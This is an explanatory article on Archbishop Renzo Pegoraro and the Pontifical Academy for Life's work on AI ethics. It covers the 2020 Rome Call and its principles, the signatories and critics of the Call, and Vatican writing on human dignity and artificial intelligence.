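# Renzo Pegoraro and the Pontifical Academy for Life on AI ethics

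## Renzo Pegoraro, the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Rome Call of 2020

Renzo Pegoraro (born 4 June 1959) is an Italian Catholic archbishop, physician and bioethicist. He heads the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies questions of human life and dignity, from embryo research to care of the dying. Since the late 2010s the Academy has also worked on artificial intelligence. Its best-known work on AI is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of principles that the Academy signed in Rome on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and an Italian government minister.

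Pope Leo XIV appointed Pegoraro president of the Academy on 27 May 2025, according to *Resignations and Appointments* (2025), from the press office of the Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government. In 2023, the year some accounts wrongly give for the appointment, he was still the Academy's chancellor, the post just below president. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, not Pegoraro, led the Academy when it launched the Rome Call, and the theologian Paolo Benanti did most to explain the idea behind it.

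### From doctor to archbishop

Pegoraro took his degree in medicine and surgery at the University of Padua in November 1985, became a priest in June 1989 and finished a postgraduate degree in moral theology in Rome in 1990. While training for the priesthood, he worked as a volunteer physician at a center near Padua that cares for about 600 people with disabilities. He now chairs the center's ethics committee, as InfoVaticana reported in *Parolin orders bishop for Renzo Pegoraro* (2026).

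Before Rome, he spent most of his career teaching and working in medical-ethics associations. In 1993 he began teaching bioethics at the Theological Faculty of Northern Italy and became secretary general of Padua's Lanza Foundation, which studies ethics in medicine and the environment. From 2000 he taught nursing ethics at Bambino Gesù, the Vatican's children's hospital in Rome. He was president of the European Society for Philosophy of Medicine and Healthcare from 2005 to 2007 and of the European Association of Centres of Medical Ethics from 2010 to 2013. According to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo appoints new head at divided Pontifical Academy for Life* (2025), secular colleagues in those circles respected him partly because he did not emphasize that he was a priest.

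He became chancellor on 1 September 2011 and served under two presidents before succeeding Paglia, who had turned 80. In his statement on taking over, Pegoraro said he wanted to continue working on subjects including artificial intelligence and biotechnologies. The Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026) records that Leo named him titular bishop of Gabi, with the personal title of archbishop, on 25 March 2026. A titular bishop has a bishop's rank but no diocese to run. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, ordained him bishop on 21 June 2026 at the center near Padua where he had once volunteered.

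### What the Academy is, and what authority it has

Pope John Paul II founded the Academy on 11 February 1994 at the suggestion of Jérôme Lejeune, a French geneticist who became its first president. Catholic News Agency recounts that Lejeune's bylaws required members to sign a declaration that every human being is a person and remains the same human being from embryo to death. That requirement ended under Pope Francis's (2016) *Statutes of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, which provided for members to be chosen "without regard for their religion". New members must still pledge to defend the value of life and the dignity of the person in keeping with Church teaching.

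Pegoraro said in May 2026 that the Academy has had non-Catholic members for the past ten years. In *Leader of Pontifical Academy for Life offers overview of academy*, the journalist Tessa Gervasini reports that he counted two Jewish members, one Muslim and two Greek Orthodox. They are a small minority in a body that had 151 members in early 2019.

Under its statutes, the Academy has a "primarily scientific" role. It studies problems, runs courses and conferences, and informs bishops, medical institutions, the press and the public of its findings. It has no power to define doctrine. The statutes provide for an ecclesiastical counsellor to ensure that its statements conform to Catholic teaching, though the office stays vacant whenever the president or chancellor is a cleric. An Academy document therefore lacks the standing of an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope, such as the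 one Leo XIV devoted to AI in May 2026. The Academy's influence on such texts is indirect. Pegoraro told Catholic News Service, in *CNS interviews the new president of the Pontifical Academy for Life*, that the Academy could make "an important contribution" to the development of papal teaching.

The Academy has faced controversy despite its limited authority. In 2022 it published a volume of theological papers, some of which appeared to suggest that couples might be justified in using contraception in certain circumstances. Conservative members complained, and The Catholic Herald described the body Pegoraro inherited as divided. Some critics trace these problems to the 2016 reform, which they regard as a break with John Paul II's legacy. Francis always rejected that view (Aleteia, 2026).

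Leo XIV kept the 2016 structure. He signed new statutes on 27 February 2026 (not in March, as Gervasini states), and the Holy See Press Office published them the next day, with immediate effect, as *Statuto della Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). The main change is a new class of "supporters", who help with the Academy's activities. The Academy's governing council appoints them for three years, with clearance from the Secretariat of State. Neither the 2016 nor the 2026 statutes mention artificial intelligence. The Academy took up the subject by interpreting its general mandate, the defense of human life and dignity, more broadly than its founders had.

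### From robots to algorithms

Pegoraro explained this widening at a press conference on 15 January 2019. His remarks are in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the Presentation of the Letter of the Holy Father* (2019). He said the Academy's older subjects included genetics, the embryo, disability and palliative care. He linked its newer ones, including robotics and artificial intelligence, to the 2016 statutes and their concern for the quality of human life at every age.

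Francis had asked the Academy to reflect on emerging technologies and to treat "life" no longer as an abstract concept but as the reality of each person and of the whole human family. Paglia told reporters a year later that decisions about people's health and livelihoods now mix human will with automatic calculation, which makes it harder to foresee their effects or settle who is responsible for them. On that view, a hospital algorithm belongs to bioethics as much as a drug trial does. He added that people directly concerned with the technology had invited the Academy to take it up.

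The Academy devoted one annual assembly to robots and another to AI. The first, "Roboethics: Humans, Machines and Health", ran from 25 to 27 February 2019. Laura Palazzani, a legal philosopher and Academy member, listed the questions then under international discussion: whether a robot can be a moral agent; how designer, builder, seller and user should share responsibility for what it does; and how societies can avoid a "robotic divide" in access to the benefits. Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches moral theology at the Gregorian University in Rome, thought the greatest danger lay less in AI itself than in ignorance of it, and in leaving decisions to a ruling class not fully prepared to make them.

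The second assembly opened on 26 February 2020 with a two-day workshop, "The 'Good' Algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health". The programme of the Pontifical Academy for Life (2020) had a session on each field. Luciano Floridi, then professor of the philosophy of information at Oxford, spoke on what kind of ethics AI needs, and Robin Wang offered a Daoist perspective. Physicians and health researchers discussed cancer care, clinical practice and access to treatment. The lawyer Federico de Montalvo spoke on the reuse of patients' data under European law.

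Pegoraro's visible part was modest. In 2019 he presented the Academy's history and mandate, while Benanti and Palazzani talked about the machines. The 2020 programme lists him among the moderators but not as the chair of any session, and he did not speak at the press conference beforehand. Afterwards he and Paglia edited the proceedings, *The good algorithm?* (2021). They also co-wrote a short article in Nature Machine Intelligence with Sinibaldi, Gastmans and four others, *Contributions from the Catholic Church to ethical reflections in the digital era* (2020). The chancellor shares by statute in running the Academy, so Pegoraro very likely helped to organize both assemblies.

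### Who wrote and signed the Rome Call

The third day of the 2020 meeting, 28 February, was a public conference called "RenAIssance", which ended with the signing of the Rome Call. The Academy had invited the leaders of Microsoft and IBM to sign it, as America (2020) reported. Paglia signed for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano, the minister for innovation, for Italy. Fortune (2020) also listed European Union officials among the signatories. But Pegoraro and Curzel (2023) write in *Rome call for AI Ethics* that David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, attended and endorsed the document but did not sign it.

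It is less clear who drafted the principles. According to a report on the site Catholic Focus, an interdisciplinary working group coordinated by the Academy drafted them. Pegoraro and his co-author Elisabetta Curzel, a press officer at the Vatican foundation that promotes the Rome Call, attribute the initiative to Francis and Paglia. They name no drafters, and Pegoraro does not say he took part. It is unknown whether he was in the working group.

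Paglia described the Rome Call as a set of shared commitments that the Academy had proposed, "not an official text of the Academy", in remarks recorded in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). He also denied that the Academy was sponsoring anything or entering an exclusive partnership with industry.

### Algorethics

The Rome Call centers on algorethics, the idea that ethical criteria should go into algorithms from the design stage onward. Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Renaissance* quotes the practical reason Paglia gave at the signing, that bringing ethics in "when everything is already decided is almost useless". By the time a hospital or a bank has bought a system, its makers have already chosen the data and the goal.

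Benanti's version of algorethics is more technical. He argued in February 2020 that because a machine works on numbers, anyone who wants it to respect values must find a way to express those values in numbers and "make good and bad evaluations computable". Francis used the word more loosely on the day of the signing. In a message quoted in The Catholic Spirit's *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, pope says*, he described algorethics as a bridge by which principles can enter digital technologies through dialogue between disciplines. In a lecture at Anáhuac University in Mexico, Pegoraro credited the term to Francis, but his article with Curzel cites a 2018 book by Benanti with the Italian word, *algoretica*, in its title.

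Pegoraro is more guarded about how much of ethics a programmer can compute than Benanti's phrase might suggest. In *The Ethics of AI in the Care for Life*, the same Mexican lecture, Pegoraro (2023) held that a machine calculates and offers solutions but cannot question the criteria it works by. Only human beings do that, and he called the capacity moral conscience. The two positions are compatible, since Benanti also treats the human being as the one who holds the values. But on Pegoraro's account, algorethics has to be mainly a discipline for the people who build and use the system, because code alone cannot supply it.

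### What the text contains

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is only a few pages long. It does not mention God or the Church, and it starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which must have made it easier for companies and a UN agency to sign.

The Rome Call has three parts. The part on ethics is about equal dignity. It requires AI to serve every human being without discrimination, to respect the environment and not to exploit the vulnerable, and it requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine. In the part on education, the signatories call for new school curricula that join the humanities to science and technology, and for offline services for the elderly during the digital transition. The part on rights contains the most concrete proposals. One is a "duty of explanation", under which individuals could learn the logic, purpose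 and objectives of an algorithm that makes decisions. Another is regulation of technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

Six principles follow:

1. Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
2. Inclusion: AI must take everyone's needs into account, so that all can benefit and develop.
3. Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
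4. Impartiality: no one should create bias or act on it.
5. Reliability: systems must be able to work reliably.
6. Security and privacy: systems must work securely and respect users' privacy.

The promise in the 2020 text is weak, since the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. In the firmer summary on the project's website, Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The call*, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. They also undertake to ask for AI that does not have profit, or the gradual replacement of people at work, as its sole goal, which leaves a company plenty of room to pursue either alongside other goals.

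### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications and uses a program to rank them. The program has learned from the files of the company's past hires, and recruiters read only the top 250.

Transparency would mean telling applicants that a program ranked them, what it looked at and what it was trying to predict. A rejected applicant could reasonably want to know whether the program ranked people by how long they were likely to stay or by how well they would work. Pegoraro reads this principle strictly, while a software vendor with trade secrets would probably settle for the looser words "in principle". In the Mexican lecture, Pegoraro complained that many algorithms are black boxes and said everything must be clear enough for others to learn from the design.

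Inclusion concerns the people missing from the old files. If the company has rarely hired anyone with a disability or a long gap in employment, the program has little basis for judging such applicants, and its designers would have to find and correct this problem before using the program. Responsibility means that the vendor and the employer both answer for the result. The website's wording is more useful here than the original because it says that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does, so a recruiter could not tell a rejected applicant that the computer decided.

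Impartiality is harder, because there is more than one way to measure bias. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, 300 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified, and the program shortlists 150 men and 100 women, all qualified. The program looks biased when all applicants are compared, because it shortlists 15 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women, but it looks fair when only qualified applicants are compared, because it shortlists half of each group. Shortlisting 125 men and 125 women would equalize the rates among all applicants, but about 42 percent of qualified men would get through, compared with 62.5 percent of qualified women. With these numbers, no shortlist of 250 qualified people satisfies both measures, and the Rome Call contains no guidance on which to prefer.

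For reliability, the company would want at least that the same application gets the same score twice and that scores bear some relation to how people later perform. The text sets no level of error that would count as failure. Security and privacy would require the company to protect the 2,000 files from theft and, on any serious reading, not to reuse them for an unrelated purpose.

The Rome Call provides for no auditor, no reports from signatories, no complaints procedure for the rejected applicant and no penalty, not even removal from the list of signatories. The company could sign, run the program and judge its own compliance by whichever measure suited it. The drafters seem to have known that goodwill would not be enough, since they wrote that legal regulation is indispensable "in some cases", though they did not specify which.

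## How the Rome Call spread after 2020 and what its critics say

After February 2020 the Vatican built an ongoing campaign around the Rome Call. By late 2026 universities, leaders of eleven religions and three more large American technology companies had joined the first five signatories. Most of this happened under Paglia. Pegoraro took over the campaign in 2025, two years after co-writing his fullest account of its purpose.

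### The RenAIssance Foundation

Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021, at Paglia's suggestion, to promote the Rome Call. It is a non-profit with its own legal personality under Church law, but it belongs to the Academy and acts on its behalf. The foundation says its tasks also include encouraging research and raising money. Its staff page from Paglia's time does not include Pegoraro and lists five people: Paglia as president, Benanti as scientific director, the Milanese priest Andrea Ciucci as coordinator, a project manager, and Elisabetta Curzel for communications.

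By October 2025 Pegoraro was president of both the Academy and the foundation. Benanti was still scientific director in August 2026. Ciucci, now the foundation's general secretary, also became chancellor of the Academy in April 2026, as The Catholic Herald (2026) reported. Pegoraro and Ciucci therefore now hold senior posts in both the Academy, which studies AI, and the foundation, which recruits AI companies to its cause.

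The RenAIssance Foundation works mostly through meetings. Its *Mission Report* (2024), covering October 2022 to October 2023, describes conferences, signings and Benanti's appointment to a United Nations advisory body on AI. It also describes a small study center, whose first paper, by Simona Bonini Baldini, was about using AI to manage migration.

### Universities and religious leaders

Eight universities signed the Rome Call at a summit at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana on 26 and 27 October 2022. They were Notre Dame, Florida, Navarra, Johannesburg, Chuo in Tokyo, SWPS in Warsaw, Schiller International in Madrid and the Catholic University of Croatia. The foundation counted 28 universities at the event, so most did not sign there. A group of deans from Latin American universities signed on 21 September 2023, at a meeting with Francis.

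Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call in the Vatican on 10 January 2023. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, signed alongside Paglia. Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh bin Bayyah signed on behalf of Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who heads both the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates. The RenAIssance Foundation (2023) says it organized the event with the Forum and the Chief Rabbinate's commission for interfaith relations.

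In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis*, Francis (2023) thanked the signatories and told them it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm. This is more demanding than anything in the Rome Call, whose six principles do not clearly rule out such a system. A government could explain the system, test it for bias, protect the files and name an official responsible for it, and still use it to decide asylum cases.

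Pegoraro and Curzel wrote in early 2023 that the major Asian religions would sign in Tokyo at the end of that year. The signing took place in Hiroshima instead, on 10 July 2024, the second day of a two-day meeting. The sixteen new signatories came from religions including Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith. The foundation counted eleven religions, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants in all. The Holy See Press Office (2024) reported that the foundation chose Hiroshima as a symbol of what technology can destroy, and that the leaders signed in the Peace Memorial Park in front of Japanese government representatives and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. Between the two religious signings, Justin Welby, then archbishop of Canterbury, added an Anglican endorsement, which Vatican News (2024) covered that May.

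The link with Abu Dhabi has lasted longest. Paglia and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah's Forum concluded a memorandum of understanding on ethical issues in research and development in May 2023, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Pegoraro met Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh, the Forum's secretary general, in the Vatican around the start of June 2026 to discuss research, education and the training of leaders. On 16 November 2026 the Academy and the Forum signed a second memorandum in Abu Dhabi, specifically on AI. The RenAIssance Foundation announced it as a way to strengthen existing cooperation, with dialogue between religions at its center. Such a memorandum normally commits the parties to work together but does not bind AI developers.

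### The companies that signed, and those that did not

The networking equipment maker Cisco was the first of the three later technology companies to join, when its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed on 24 April 2024 (Wooden, 2024, *Pope meets head of Cisco as AI ethics pact continues to grow*). The chipmaker Qualcomm followed on 13 June 2025. Pegoraro had been the Academy's president for just over two weeks, but Paglia, by then president emeritus, appeared at the signing with Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon.

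Salesforce, which sells business software, signed the Rome Call on 27 October 2025, and this time Pegoraro spoke for the Vatican. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), he called the signing "of extraordinary value" and argued that a company of this kind can build ethics into the "DNA" of AI from the design stage.

The Rome Call has more than 34 signatories, though the exact total is hard to establish. The figure of 34 includes the five from 2020, the eight universities, the two religious leaders who signed in January 2023, the sixteen who signed in Hiroshima and the three later technology companies. It leaves out the Latin American deans and many smaller organizations. Recent additions to the RenAIssance Foundation's list of civil-society supporters include a school in Dallas and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Shia Muslim organization.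 Individuals can also join as endorsers, and at least 19 have done so, most of them academics.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have very likely not signed the Rome Call. When Salesforce signed, the foundation named Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as examples of technology companies that had signed. Because these were only examples, the omission of the other four isn't proof, but the foundation publicized Cisco's signing and would very likely have publicized one by OpenAI.

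Executives from all four companies attended a conference on AI in Rome in 2025, according to Quartz's *The Pope has a message for AI executives*. Pegoraro and Curzel also list Facebook, now Meta, among the organizations to which the campaign had brought the Rome Call by 2022. The campaign does reach some developers, since Microsoft develops AI models and IBM has long sold AI systems, but it still seems to lack several of the companies whose design decisions matter most.

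### Pegoraro's case for the Rome Call

Pegoraro and Curzel published their article in *Medicina y Ética*, a Mexican bioethics journal, in the spring of 2023. Both worked for the institutions behind the Rome Call, so they describe the campaign from the inside. Much of the article is about care, and it reads like the work of a physician.

Pegoraro and Curzel begin with three areas where AI closely affects individuals. The first is surveillance. Drawing on the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff, they describe companies that infer personal facts users never chose to share, and consent forms that are sometimes deliberately vague. The second is care of the elderly. Their examples include a Californian system that monitors a person at home through six cameras with sound recorders. They accept that such tools may help when paid carers are expensive and family carers are few, but worry about the effects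 on privacy and the relationship between doctor and patient.

Their third area is medicine, where the article's most telling example is DeepMind Health, a British company under Google's parent company. Its software gave correct indications for eye diseases in 94 percent of cases, they write, but it had also acquired sensitive data on 1.6 million patients without informing them. The company set up an ethics committee after the scandal, but Google took it over fully in 2018 and, in their words, "the issue was put aside".

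Their main worry from these cases is what they call fragmentation. A hospital can hand one part of a patient's care to an app, another to a sensor and a third to a program that analyzes the data. Each may work well while nobody looks after the person as a whole. They think the same could happen far beyond medicine, because AI is a general technology that changes how people do almost everything. Their remedy is algorethics, which they describe as a source of guidance rather than "an instrument of restraint".

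This is also why Pegoraro and Curzel want companies involved. They divide the work among institutions that hold values, technology firms that put solutions into practice, and politicians who regulate the limits. On this view, the Academy can say what dignity requires, but it needs firms to design accordingly and governments to stop them when they do not. Pegoraro and Curzel call agreement on shared aspirations with partners "capable of making the difference" a first step. They present the Rome Call as a cultural movement, which is more modest than a system of control.

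They give little evidence that the Rome Call has had an effect. They write that many companies have tried to make its vision their own, but name none that changed a product. They say universities decided to join and to develop courses that fill a gap in their teaching, but don't name a course. They report a presentation to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 32 governments, and an online conference in September 2020 at which the FAO, Microsoft and IBM discussed using AI to feed a growing population. They also cite Stanford University's AI Index for 2021, which ranked the Rome Call among the previous year's five leading topics in AI ethics. This ranking measures attention, and they cite it as proof of "media impact".

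They add that the pandemic showed the Rome Call's "prophetic value" by making people care about health data and the place of human beings at work. But the pandemic would have done that without the Rome Call. The DeepMind story also weakens their argument, because it shows a company responding to a scandal with an ethics body that made little lasting difference, which is the risk of relying on a company's promises.

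Pegoraro returned to the subject on 25 May 2026, ten days after the date of Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. That day the Academy and the consultancy Deloitte held a conference at the Lateran Palace in Rome on AI, aging populations and changes in work. Fabio Pompei, who heads Deloitte's Central Mediterranean business, and Qu Dongyu, who had signed the Rome Call for the FAO in 2020, spoke at the opening.

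Pegoraro said that the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). He added that AI can be a precious aid but cannot decide on its own what is right, what is human or what deserves protection, and that human beings keep that responsibility. He also asked who is guiding the changes in work and the economy, by what criteria, and with what effects on the most vulnerable.

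The confirmation he had in mind seems to be that the problems the Academy pointed to in 2020 have become pressing and that a pope has now addressed them at length. That claim is fair, but his remarks at the Lateran offered no evidence on whether the Rome Call has done much about those problems.

### Criticisms and replies

One criticism appeared within about a week of the first signing, when Zona-M's blog post *Vatican calls for ethics* (2020) asked in its headline whether the Vatican's call was "only for corporations". A UN agency and an Italian minister signed on the first day, so strictly it never was. But the RenAIssance Foundation does favor powerful organizations. In *Join Us*, which sets out its conditions for signatories, it looks for organizations whose size, credibility and impact could speed up AI ethics in important sectors. Pegoraro defended that choice when Salesforce signed,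 arguing that global leaders have the money and expertise to turn the principles into working solutions. He is right that someone has to persuade the people who build the systems, but his argument does less to explain what happens if persuasion fails.

That problem affects every voluntary code. On the day of the first signing, Kahn (2020) reported criticism of voluntary AI principles in general in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* and described Facebook, Google and Amazon as "notably absent". A company that dislikes a voluntary code can stay away without penalty, and one that signs can usually decide for itself how much to change. Pegoraro and Curzel partly answer this criticism by leaving the setting of limits to governments and saying that AI needs specific regulation to protect people's right to know what happens to their data.

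Other objections concern the Rome Call itself, and the clearest is about enforcement. The 2020 text does not call for reports, but the foundation's conditions for joining are somewhat stricter. Signatories must make concrete commitments to apply the principles and promise to report what they do. The conditions include no deadline, outside audit or penalty, and do not specify who reads the reports or what counts as a concrete commitment.

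People involved in the Rome Call campaign knew about auditing. The Pontifical Academy for Life drew up the programme for the Notre Dame summit with IBM and the university, and it included a keynote by Luciano Floridi on the second morning about ethics-based auditing of AI and why it matters. Fifteen minutes after his slot ended, a ceremony began at which eight universities signed the Rome Call, which does not provide for audits.

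Pegoraro came closest to answering this objection in October 2025, when he said that the task was "not just a matter of stating abstract ethical principles" but of putting them into practice. He agreed with the critics about the goal, but he proposed that companies do this through their own design work, which also leaves them to check the results themselves.

Firms also gain from signing. The foundation says it offers them official membership, a network of like-minded organizations, and visibility for their endorsement on its website. In return, they must publicize the Rome Call. Neither side hides this exchange. A company that means to improve may deserve some credit in advance, but one with no such intention gets the same photograph in the Vatican. Pegoraro did not address this point in his published remarks on Salesforce or at the Deloitte conference.

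The Rome Call's principles are mostly too general to rule anything out, though a company could hardly sign it and then defend deliberate discrimination or secret use of people's files. The hard choices in AI are usually about how much error to accept, which measure of fairness to use, or whether a machine should make a certain decision at all, and the Rome Call offers little help with those. Francis's example of the asylum seeker shows that a Catholic leader can state a rule that actually forbids something. Pegoraro and Curzel would probably reply that the document exists to guide people rather than restrain them. That aim is coherent, but it means nobody can point to the Rome Call to stop a particular product.

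An organization may join the Rome Call only if it has not adopted policies or taken actions "incompatible with the Call's principles". A strict reading would probably exclude any large technology company with a record of security flaws or privacy complaints, so the foundation must be reading the condition loosely. The condition also applies only to conduct before joining, and the foundation's terms include no procedure for reviewing a company that breaks the principles afterward. Microsoft and IBM have been signatories for more than six years.

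The last objection is about the Academy's independence. *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, from the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, describes how IBM helped organize the Notre Dame summit, one of its vice presidents moderated a panel, and its research director, Dario Gil, spoke with Paglia at the start of the signing ceremony. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promoted the Rome Call in three videos. Deloitte advises businesses on technology. The foundation also seeks donations, and its 2022–23 report gives no income figures.

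Governments are also close to this work. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, presented Pegoraro's talks with the Forum as part of the UAE president's vision.

None of this shows that a company or a government has shaped what the Academy teaches. The more likely effect is that the Academy avoids criticizing signatories in public, because its campaign needs them. In 2020 Paglia denied that the Academy was sponsoring anyone or entering an exclusive partnership. His denial addressed favoritism between companies, but not reliance on companies as a group.

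### What signing has changed

To credit the Rome Call with changing a company's practice, one would want evidence that the practice changed after the company signed, and some reason to think signing caused the change. This is hard to establish for Salesforce, for example. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022) described the company's Office of Ethical and Humane Use and its policy on how customers may use its products. Both existed three years before Salesforce signed, so neither can be a result of signing.

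The other companies also presented the Rome Call as a match for what they already believed, which, if true, means that signing required little of them. Robbins said the Rome Call's principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about technology, as quoted in Wind Press' *American giant Cisco signs Vatican's "Rome Call for AI Ethics"*. Amon said the Rome Call complements Qualcomm's own Responsible AI Principles, according to Cibeles.

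Universities look like a more promising place to find effects of the Rome Call, since a new course is easier to trace than a change in software. But the University of Florida already had a university-wide AI initiative, under its provost, when it signed in 2022, so signing did not prompt that initiative.

Pegoraro and Curzel name no company that changed a product or policy because of the Rome Call, and neither does the foundation in its 2022–23 report or its Salesforce announcement. They were best placed to publicize such a case and had every reason to. Some company may still have made a change quietly. For example, the chief executive's signature might have helped an engineer who wanted more time to test a system for bias. The reports that signatories promise could settle the question if they describe what a company did before and after it joined.

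The effect on religious organizations is easier to see. Religions for Peace, an international interfaith body whose Japanese branch helped organize the Hiroshima meeting, was still using the six principles two years later. Its *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) credits them to the Academy and tightens one. It requires AI systems to be "understandable to all", whereas the 2020 text required only that they be explainable in principle.

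## Human dignity, human enhancement and AI in medicine, 2024 and 2025

The Rome Call largely takes human dignity for granted. In February 2024 the Academy held an assembly in Rome, called "Human: Meanings and Challenges", on the underlying question of what is distinctive about human beings.

### The 2024 assembly

The assembly ran from 12 to 14 February and brought together more than twenty academics. Paglia, still president, said the subject was urgent because humanity risked disappearing, either by destroying itself or by "overcoming", apparently meaning replacement by something no longer human. According to Tulloch's *Vatican hosts conference on technological progress and human identity*, Paglia saw climate change, nuclear power and emerging technologies as three ways humanity could now drive itself extinct. The Pontifical Academy for Life's draft programme, *PAV XXIX General Assembly*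 (2023), listed the philosopher William Desmond as the opening lecturer and Pegoraro as one of two moderators of the opening session.

Two of the speakers met the press on the first day, and their remarks are in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the General Assembly* (2024). The economist Mariana Mazzucato wanted governments to set shared goals for the economy instead of only correcting market failures. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili addressed the assembly's question more directly. He thought AI would probably replicate human intelligence, intuition and creativity one day, and that people should prepare for conscious machines. But he did not expect a machine to think or feel like a human, because being human also depends on physical surroundings, relationships, shared culture and memory.

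Pope Francis received the participants that morning. In *Address of the Holy Father*, Francis (2024) declined to take a stand for or against technology in general. He also said it "does not work" to treat natural processes as authentically human and artificial ones as not. He opposed a picture of the person as "an aggregate of reproducible performances" that a programmer could express in numerical code. Having acknowledged that "talking machines" appear to have language, he suggested looking for what is specific to human beings "upstream of language", in emotion, desire and intention.

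Pegoraro's remarks to the press were brief and mostly practical. He said the Academy was returning to "the anthropological question" of what a human being is and wanted to combine humanistic, scientific and religious views of it, but he did not offer his own answer. He then announced the publication of the proceedings, a prize for a Haitian anesthetist and a concert of Messiaen.

### Transhumanism and enhancement

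Transhumanists want to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits. Pegoraro did not mention transhumanism at the 2024 press conference, at the one for the 2023 assembly, or in his long interview as the new president in July 2025. One has to infer his view from his more general remarks about technology and the person.

The best evidence comes from the February 2023 assembly on "converging technologies", a term for the combined use of biotechnology, nanotechnology, information technology and the sciences of the mind and brain. The Academy took up neuroscience as part of this topic. Laura Palazzani gave the example of a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands for a machine. It can allow a paralyzed patient to communicate, but a healthy person might use one to increase their mental abilities.

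According to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the results of the 28th General Assembly* (2023), Pegoraro first described the technologies' promise for health, the environment and the fight against poverty, then turned to the "fears, risks and uncertainties". He wanted people to judge the technologies by the values of the person and his or her integrity, solidarity, the value of human life, justice and the common good. He called for up-to-date laws and better education in using the technologies.

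Other speakers addressed enhancement directly. Paglia recalled that the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro had described today's humanity as the last organic generation and said a synthetic one would follow. Palazzani wanted to judge technologies case by case, limit invasive and irreversible changes above all, and create new human rights to define the limits.

Pegoraro's list of values fits Palazzani's approach better than it fits a general ban. By his criteria, an implant that lets a paralyzed patient speak is plainly good, and an employer who pressed healthy staff to have one would violate their integrity. A healthy adult who freely wants a safe implant is a harder case. Justice is a reason to worry about people who cannot afford one, but that concern could justify subsidies as easily as prohibition. Integrity might be a reason to refuse, but someone would have to explain why the implant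 damages a person when a vaccine, which also changes a healthy body, does not. After Francis's address in 2024, a Catholic can hardly object just because the implant is artificial.

Pegoraro did not draw that line in his remarks. A later Vatican document (2026), which neither he nor the Academy issued, has a section on transhumanism that presents life as a gift and discusses shaping one's identity "starting from the body given". This could be a basis for a limit, though mainly for people who already believe their body was given to them.

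Sitting beside Pegoraro in 2023, Roger Strand of the University of Bergen said that ethics committees protect research subjects during a project but have little influence on how its results later affect society. He thought societies might need generations to learn to govern technology well. If he is right, the laws and education that Pegoraro asked for will often come too late.

By 2025 Pegoraro seemed to worry more about data than about implants. He told Catholic News Service that technologies can help people live more fully or become "terrible tools for control and manipulation", and he linked this danger to the personal data large companies hold. He thought European Union rules and UN studies were not enough, and he wanted a worldwide debate and a "grand coalition" for the respect of data.

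### The argument of Antiqua et nova

On 28 January 2025 the Holy See published *Antiqua et Nova*, its fullest comparison of human and artificial intelligence up to that time. The note came from two Holy See departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, not from the Academy. In his July 2025 interview, Pegoraro recommended it as an anthropological reflection that offers "criteria for discernment", but did not discuss its argument.

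The dicasteries first discuss what "intelligence" means. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy described the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A machine passes the Turing test if a person cannot tell its behavior from a human's. Both define intelligence by results. The dicasteries object that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, and that producing the right answers is only part of it.

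*Antiqua et Nova* follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing step-by-step reasoning from the direct grasp of a truth, which reasoning needs as its starting point. It also describes human intelligence as embodied, relational and open to truth. Intelligence is embodied because body and soul form a single nature, and people learn from an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset. It is relational because people learn with and through others. It is open to truth because people want to know why things are as they are, even when the answer is of no use to them. For believers, that search leads to God.

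AI, in contrast, performs tasks by computing with data. The dicasteries accept that it works very fast and often matches or surpasses what people can do, but they deny that it thinks, because it has no body and no personal history of growing up among others. They prefer to call it a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

They then turn from intelligence to personhood, arguing that only a human being is a moral agent, because only a human being chooses freely, accepts the consequences and can follow a conscience. A chatbot can produce sympathetic words, but in their view real empathy means entering into another person's experience, and the body is central to that. They conclude that AI is "a tool, not a person", and that passing it off as a person to defraud someone is a grave wrong. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, also treats machines as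 tools.

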